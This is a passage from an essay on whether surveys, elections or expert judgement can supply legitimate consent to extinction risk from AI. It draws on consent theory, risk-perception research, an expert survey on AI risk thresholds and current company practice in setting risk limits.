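Extinction risk from AI is hard to fit into such a system. A few companies would endanger everyone, and almost nobody else could endanger the companies in return. The companies could offer benefits instead, such as cheap medicine, but people would have to receive them before the catastrophe, because nobody would be left to compensate afterwards. Someone who died before the benefits reached their country would have borne the risk and received nothing in return.

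Hansson also objected that asking for informed consent means asking the public to accept or reject a finished proposal, when people should also help develop the alternatives. This objection applies to surveys, because a respondent who has to choose between superintelligence now and never cannot propose building it in 20 years under international inspection.

### Actual, hypothetical and collective consent

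Nobody could opt out of a deliberately altered climate either. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Wong examined three kinds of consent that might make such a project legitimate.

Actual consent, which Wong calls explicit consent, is direct agreement. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get from everyone geoengineering would affect, and impossible in principle to get from people who do not yet exist. It is also unclear how people could be properly informed when scientists are deeply uncertain, or how they could agree voluntarily when they cannot opt out.

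Implied consent is inferred from how people act in similar situations, as Starr inferred it from accident records. This requires an objective way to tell which risks are similar, and assumes that people apply the same values in different parts of life. It also lets whoever makes the inference decide for everyone else.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under suitable conditions, such as being rational and impartial. It is the easiest kind of consent to use because nobody has to be asked, but it is unclear why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone. If a decision is legitimate because it is fair, it is legitimate without the hypothetical agreement.

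A survey answer concerns a choice that nobody has offered the respondent, so it is best treated as evidence about hypothetical consent. It is much better evidence than a philosopher's guess, but the taxi passengers can still complain that their driver never asked them, even if the driver correctly guessed that they would accept the jump.

Critics of geoengineering often assume that people cannot consent if they cannot decide directly. Wong calls this an unwarranted leap, because the kind of consent required depends on one's view of democracy. For someone who believes in representative democracy, it may be enough that people would accept the institution that decides. Someone who thinks everyone affected should take part will want something closer to actual consent.

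People who trust Congress to decide do not need a survey of 1,000 Americans for permission, though Congress may find it useful. People who want everyone to take part will object that the other adults in the country had no say. A random sample can show what the rest of the population thinks, but its members have no authority to give permission on everyone else's behalf.

Wong also mentions group consent, which a group gives as a whole, and says its justification remains controversial. One difficulty is how to combine people's answers. A perfect survey might find, for example, that 10% of people would tolerate no risk of extinction, 25% would tolerate a risk of one in a million, 30% one in 1,000 and 35% one in 100.

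| Rule for the group | Highest risk the group accepts | Share who would accept it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to agree | None | 100% |
| Three quarters have to agree | 1 in a million | 90% |
| More than half have to agree | 1 in 1,000 | 65% |
| Take the average answer | About 1 in 260 | 35% |

The same answers give very different limits depending on the rule used to combine them, and the survey cannot show which rule is right. Pollsters could ask people which rule they prefer, but they would then need a rule for combining those answers.

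### Preferences as a guide for policy

A welfare economist could reply that officials should look to surveys for people's values, not their permission. Every decision officials make, including a decision to do nothing, puts some value on safety, and that value should come from the people affected. A good survey would keep officials and companies from substituting their own preferences for everyone else's. Without one, a government that set a limit of one in a million might be a thousand times stricter or laxer than its citizens wanted and have no way to tell.

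Regulators rarely set risk limits by systematically comparing costs with benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they took their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and estimated the benefits from company revenues. Revenue would miss much of what AI might offer, such as fundamental scientific advances.

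Economists often judge a policy by whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle. After extinction, no one would be left to pay or be paid. People could be paid beforehand to bear the risk, but some might refuse any sum. If the test includes them, each of them has a veto. If analysts leave them out or cap the sum they can demand, the policy imposes the risk on people who refused it. Hansson described the same dilemma.

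The calculation has even less to do with consent if it includes beings who do not yet exist. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that people who want to maximize total wellbeing might risk human extinction for a future full of blissful AI systems, even if the public had voted to keep humans in control. It argues that letting a worldview most people reject guide the technology would be "profoundly undemocratic".

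The commentary gives little evidence that anyone at an AI company would act this way, and it acknowledges that the people it names may not endorse extinction. But it is right that a total including trillions of future minds could favour a gamble that every living person would refuse. If the minds at stake were human, the total could also rule out a gamble that everyone alive would accept.

The economists' argument is a good reason to run the survey and take the results seriously. But it doesn't establish who may impose the risk, which depends on where the officials who use the survey get their authority.

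### A vote by an informed electorate

Häggström agrees that individual informed consent does not suit large engineering projects, but thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". The risk of extinction is only part of the reason, because Häggström expects the companies' plans to cause havoc throughout the labour market and transform every aspect of society even if they succeed. Such consent would require campaigns centred on AI risk and well-informed voters, and in August 2025 Häggström saw neither. In The Argument's poll the following summer, few voters made AI a top issue.

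An election has several advantages over even a perfect survey. Every adult citizen can take part, under a rule that everyone knows beforehand. Opponents can campaign, and voters can hold the winners responsible. The losers also have a reason to accept the result, because they may win next time and reverse the decision.

Voters can try to reverse a decision at the next election, but not if the decision leads to extinction. A country could require a larger majority for such a decision, as many constitutions do for changes that are hard to undo. But if 99% of the world's adults voted yes, more than 50 million would still have voted no.

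A national vote would also leave out most of the people at risk, just as the village vote in Wolfenschiessen left out the neighbouring municipalities. Even a unanimous yes from US adults would come from only about 3% of humanity.

Wong describes a proposal that would avoid a world referendum. In work on geoengineering, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer suggested that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing body clearly qualifies for AI. Governments could try to create one by treaty, but many people live under governments they did not elect, and those governments' signatures would be weak evidence of what their people want.

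### Expert knowledge and public values

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) gives reason to worry about what an electorate would decide. He argued that people neglect probabilities, judge risks by vivid examples and pick up fears from one another. In his view, democracies should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes, so they need experts to compare risks and weigh costs against benefits. Mistaken fears can kill people, as when many Americans drove long distances instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although driving was more dangerous.

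Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 2006 that fears often express people's views about how society should work. People who value individual freedom and people who value equality tend to fear different things, and an expert who dismisses such a fear as a mistake may also be dismissing a value. Sunstein answered that people's loyalties often distort their beliefs about facts, and that a government should not act on a factual error just because a whole community shares it.

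Experts' measures of risk also reflect values. Slovic gave the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell but deaths per thousand miners rose. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure you choose, and that choice depends on whether you care more about the country's coal supply or about the miners.

Both sides are partly right. Someone who thinks a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb is wrong, whatever their values, but people who want more protection from risks that others impose on them are not making a factual mistake.

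Sunstein's remedy also needs experts who agree on the facts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed that they disagree about the risk of extinction. Correcting the public might also make it more afraid, because the college graduates who answered in the "1 in X" format estimated a far lower risk than either the experts or the superforecasters did.

Häggström gives a case in which experts settled such a question alone. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists concluded that this was very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Although a public vote would have added nothing to the physics, their analysis could not determine how much remaining doubt was acceptable on behalf of everyone alive.

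In medicine, doctors estimate the risks of an operation and the patient decides whether it is worth having. A Jehovah's Witness may agree with the doctors about the odds of dying without a blood transfusion and still refuse it on religious grounds. If decisions about AI were divided in a similar way, experts would mostly estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the people exposed would decide what probability to tolerate. Experts would still have to say how uncertain their estimates were, since people may reasonably tolerate less risk when the estimate is poor.

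### Preferences that the question creates

Treating a survey answer as consent assumes that people already have a limit for the survey to measure. In a 1991 article subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", Fischhoff questioned whether people have ready-made values on every subject that researchers ask about. People are more likely to have them when a choice is familiar and simple, its consequences are certain, and they have experienced those consequences before. A choice about extinction meets none of these conditions. People may care deeply about their families and the future without having worked out what that implies for a choice between a 1% and a 0.1% risk.

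Slovic made a related argument in 1995, using experiments on gambling. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second. The way the question is asked helps to produce the preference, so these people have no single ranking of the bets for a researcher to find. If the question also helps to produce people's limits on extinction risk, the perfect survey imagined above could not exist, because there would be no earlier preference for it to measure.

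But consent does not require a preference formed in advance. Few patients have a view on surgery versus radiotherapy before they fall ill. They form one over days or weeks, with a doctor's help, and their consent is still valid. In 1993 Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed a similar approach for surveys of environmental values, in which researchers should help people build a preference instead of trying to uncover an existing one. Researchers would break the decision into parts, show people the trade-offs and let them revise answers that conflict.

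This is a good reply, but it works better for patients. A patient can get a second opinion and talk to people who have had the same operation, and the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest. Nobody has experienced extinction, and whoever pays for the survey may have a stake in the result. As a safeguard, AI companies could choose one research team and their critics another, with participants assigned to the teams at random. If both groups of participants arrived at similar limits, their answers would probably reflect their own views more than the researchers' influence.

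A deliberative poll can give a few hundred people the time and access to opposing experts they need to work out what risk they are willing to accept, but the other 8 billion people would not have done this. To apply the result to them, we would have to claim that they would agree if they went through the same process, which is only hypothetical consent.

### People who cannot answer

The survey includes only adults. Leaving out children could raise the measured risk limit, because they have the most years of life to lose. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well, and people cared only about how long they themselves would live. By the standard-gamble formula, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67%, someone with 40 years left up to 33%, and a child with 80 years left up to 20%.

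In medicine, others can decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Parents could similarly answer for their children, but they might misjudge what their children would want, as relatives misjudged patients' wishes in the hospital study that Bostrom cites.

Consent is even harder to apply to people not yet born. Gunderson (2008) argued in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that the debate over whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is philosophically confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such changes. With genetic changes, there will at least be people who live with the decision. If humanity goes extinct, later generations never exist, so no one in them has had a risk imposed without consent.

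Someone may think that losing the whole human future would be the worst part of extinction, and this can be an excellent reason to refuse the risk. But that reason concerns what would be lost, not who has consented. People who will never live cannot give permission, so a survey can only measure how much the future matters to people alive now.

Some people may also lose the right to refuse. Pacaol and Tumulak argue in *Earned Consent* (2026) that geoengineering could go ahead over the objections of those most responsible for the emissions behind the climate crisis. Supporters of AI who present it as a rescue from other dangers, such as nuclear war, might try a similar argument. It would apply to few people, because most people did not build nuclear weapons and have done nothing to forfeit a say in whether to risk extinction.

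### What AI experts want limits to rest on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in the autumn of 2024 how society should set limits on risks from AI. Of the 379 people invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Questions were optional, and about 130 people answered those on how to justify limits.

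| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| **What risk limits should be based on** | |
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| People's revealed preferences | −0.02 |
| **Who should give input** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |
| **Who should set limits** | |
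| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The score of −0.02 means the experts were neutral about Starr's method, which relies on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. The statement they rated did not cover surveys that ask what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate, so the score does not show that the experts rejected public opinion.

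The statement about expert opinion proposed using surveys to base limits on the level of risk that "a diverse set of experts considers to be acceptable". There was no equivalent statement about surveying the public, so the results cannot show whether these experts would have supported that. Their moderate agreement with surveying experts is a little surprising, because acceptable risk depends on values as well as technical knowledge.

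Participants gave more support to input from the people most affected (1.04) than to input from the public (0.66). That makes sense for a biased hiring program, which harms some people much more than others. For extinction, the two groups are the same, so the difference has no clear meaning. Some participants thought that the public often knows too little about the technology to give useful input. This is a better objection to asking people how likely a catastrophe is than to asking what risk they would tolerate.

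The sample limits what we can conclude from the scores. Over 60% of participants lived in the United States, Britain or France, and more than half of those invited did not take part. A difference like that between 0.63 and 0.59 is too small to matter. But the strong opposition to letting AI companies set limits on their own is hard to attribute to the sample, especially since about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector.

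### Who decides now

AI companies mostly still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with airlines, whose acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents is set by the US aviation regulator. AI developers write their own criteria and apply them differently. When a system crosses a threshold, some companies withhold it or stop developing it, while others add safeguards.

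Most of these thresholds describe capabilities, not probabilities of harm. If a survey produced a limit of one in 10,000, developers would have to estimate how likely their system was to cause a catastrophe before they could apply it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave one out.

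Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose a solution, but they say that affected members of the public should be among those who help work out what risk is acceptable. They also mention proposals to gather public input through stakeholder panels. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty.

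They also describe how the total risk can grow without anyone agreeing to it. Many developers ask only how much risk a new system adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Suppose each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, starting from zero. By the sixth release, the total would be 0.6%, which is too high for someone who would tolerate 0.5%, but a company that compared its system only with the fifth would report an increase of 0.1 points.
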